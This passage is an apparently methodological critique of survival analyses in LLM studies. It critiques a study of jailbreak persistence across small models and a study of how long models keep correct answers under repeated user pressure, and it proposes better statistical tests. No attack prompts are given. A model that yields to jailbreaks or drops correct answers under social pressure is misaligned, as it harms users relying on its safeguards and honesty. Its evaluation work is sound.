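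The study passes several of the checks. The unit is clear, every prompt has the same cap, and no other ending competes with the jailbreak. The medians are another matter:

| Model | Prompts jailbroken | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 | Published median | Kaplan-Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 60 | 92% | 90% | 2 | Not reached |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 57% | 48% | 2 | From 6 to 10 |
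| Qwen3 4B | 4 of 60 | 97% | 93% | 6 | Not reached |

Topol states that the medians come from the Kaplan-Meier curves, but a median of 2 would require half the prompts to fail by the second attempt, and with Llama 90% survived all ten attempts. According to the notes to Topol's results table, a dash replaces the median when more than half the prompts are censored, so Llama and Qwen should both have dashes.

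The published figures look like medians among the jailbroken prompts alone. Qwen's results support this. One of its four jailbreaks came at attempt 4. The other three had a median of 8, and one of them came by attempt 5. If that one came no later than attempt 4, the median of all four is exactly 6, the average of 4 and 8.

As a result, Llama and Phi-3 appear to fail equally fast, although Phi-3 failed on five times as many prompts. But with a cap of ten attempts, the restricted mean run length is about 9.3 attempts for Llama and between 6 and 7 for Phi-3.

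Topol calls the censoring "informative" in the everyday sense that surviving ten attempts is evidence of robustness. In statistics, the word would mean that the estimates need correcting. The paper's limitations section uses the statistical sense and assumes that censoring is non-informative, which is safe here because every prompt had the same cap.

Phi-3's hazard falls from an average of about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts to about 3% over the next five. This is more likely to be because the easiest prompts fail first than because safety guardrails weaken during attempts 1 to 6, which Topol describes as a critical window. Each attempt starts a fresh conversation, so the chance of harm on any given prompt should stay the same. Prompts clearly differed, since Phi-3 failed on 16 of 20 requests for misinformation and 5 of 20 about illegal activities.

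Differences between prompts can reproduce the whole decline even if each prompt's rate is constant. If the rates followed a Beta distribution with α = 0.25 and β = 0.9, 57% of prompts would survive five attempts and 48% would survive ten, which matches the Phi-3 figures. This doesn't prove the explanation, because two adjustable parameters can easily fit two numbers, but it shows that the decline doesn't require any change within a run.

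The right advice depends on why the hazard falls. Topol suggests resetting the context during the critical window, but the experiment already reset it before every attempt. Topol also suggests that a model with a high success rate but a rapidly falling hazard may suit brief interactions. If the hazard falls because of differences between prompts, a brief interaction happens when the hazard is highest.

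The judge adds more uncertainty. It disagreed with human labels on 17.1% of 749 test cases and gave an inconclusive verdict on another 6.4%. Topol doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless outputs, it would flag at least one output for 9.6% of prompts with ten harmless outputs, or about six prompts in 60. That would account for all of Llama's jailbreaks and exceed Qwen's total. Phi-3's 31 jailbreaks are much harder to explain this way, because the judge would have to make far more errors on Phi-3's outputs than on Llama's.

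Topol reports a significant difference between Llama and Qwen in the General Harm category, with a p-value of 0.037. One model had four jailbreaks in 20 prompts and the other had none in 20, and an exact test of those counts gives a p-value of 0.11.

### Cumulative drift and immortal time

Li and colleagues studied wrong answers under repeated pressure and found that greater cumulative drift was associated with a lower hazard (hazard ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the model). They describe cumulative drift as protective, but whether that is right depends on how they measure it.

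They convert each user message into a vector that represents its meaning. The drift at a turn is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that message's vector and the previous one's, so it is zero for two identical messages. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values so far. It never decreases as a conversation continues, because no term can be negative.

Suppose every turn adds 0.5 to a conversation's drift total, and drift has no effect on the model. A conversation that fails after two additions has a total of 1.0, while one that lasts for eight has a total of 4.0. An analyst who compares final totals will find that high drift goes with long survival, only because longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift.

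Medical researchers call this *immortal-time bias*. Immortal time is a period when the outcome can't occur because of how the researchers defined the groups. Researchers first identified the bias in the 1970s, according to *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025). The classic example is heart transplants. Patients have to live long enough to receive a heart, so comparing recipients with non-recipients makes the transplant look beneficial even if it does nothing.

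*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a later example involving 22,620 patients in Ontario discharged after hospital treatment for chronic lung disease. The researchers counted patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days, and found a 29% lower hazard of death among users. But patients who died in the first week had little chance to fill a prescription, so most of them counted as non-users.

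One remedy for immortal time bias is to update the exposure as time passes. *The association between cardiovascular medication use and survival*, a study of pancreatic cancer, updated each patient's cumulative drug exposure daily. Li and colleagues do the equivalent in their Cox models, which compare conversations at the same turn using the drift accumulated by then, so immortal time shouldn't produce the hazard ratios of 0.2 to 0.8.

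Their accelerated failure time models are more vulnerable. These models predict the logarithm of the failure time with one equation per conversation, so each conversation must have a single set of drift values. If the cumulative value includes every turn up to the failure, longer conversations have more drift simply because they have more turns.

Two details suggest that a conversation's length could be inferred from the data. First, the study analysed 36,951 turns, which is not a multiple of 8 or 9, so some conversations contributed fewer turns than a complete one, as would happen if the analysts dropped the turns after a failure. Second, the log-normal version has a prediction error of 0.000 at the eighth and last round. An error that low would be remarkable for a real forecast but easy to achieve if the inputs revealed the length. It could also arise if the scoring treated conversations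 that reached round 8 as failures.

Li and colleagues found a consistent pattern across their types of model, and they take this as robust evidence that the drift features are predictive. If the accelerated failure time models have immortal time bias, their agreement with the Cox models adds little support for that conclusion.

The Cox result has a different weakness, because only surviving conversations accumulate drift. Suppose 100 conversations have large early shifts and 100 have small ones, and half of each group is fragile. Large shifts cause 80% of the fragile conversations to fail early, small shifts cause 20% to fail, and all the others survive. The large-shift group then has 10 fragile conversations among 60 survivors, and the small-shift group has 40 among 90. If fragile conversations have a 30% hazard at the next turn and the rest have none, the hazard is 5% in the large-shift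 group and 13% in the small-shift group. The hazard ratio for large versus small shifts is 0.375, well within the published range, even though no conversation has adapted.

A frailty term can partly account for such differences. Li and colleagues include one in their baseline Cox model, but the published ratios come from a second model whose formula has none.

Drift may also be a proxy for the content of the messages. The conversations come from the benchmark in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which uses eight standard follow-ups, such as "Are you sure?" and an insult, in random order. Eight messages form only 28 pairs, so the drift between follow-ups has at most 28 values, apart from small differences due to wording. If a large shift is harmful, the cause may be the message that follows it rather than the change in meaning. The Cox models adjust for message length but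 not message type.

One passage in the paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with more than 7.8 for the low-risk group. This is hard to reconcile with a protective effect of cumulative drift, unless the groups were based on predicted risk instead.

A *landmark analysis* would be a simple check. *Association Between Cumulative Chemotherapy Exposure and Survival Outcomes* uses one at four months, including only patients who were still alive then. An analyst could similarly take the conversations still correct after turn 3 and compare their later survival according to the drift they had accumulated by then. But Yang and colleagues warn that a landmark analysis reduces one bias but introduces another, because it selects survivors.

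The benchmark allows a better test because it randomizes the order of the messages and keeps scoring answers after the first wrong one. An analyst could take all conversations that began with the same three messages, in any order, and compare accuracy at turn 5 across those orders, whether or not the model had already failed. This would keep every conversation in the comparison and hold the content of the early messages constant. If accumulated drift protects a model, orders with more drift should lead to more correct answers.
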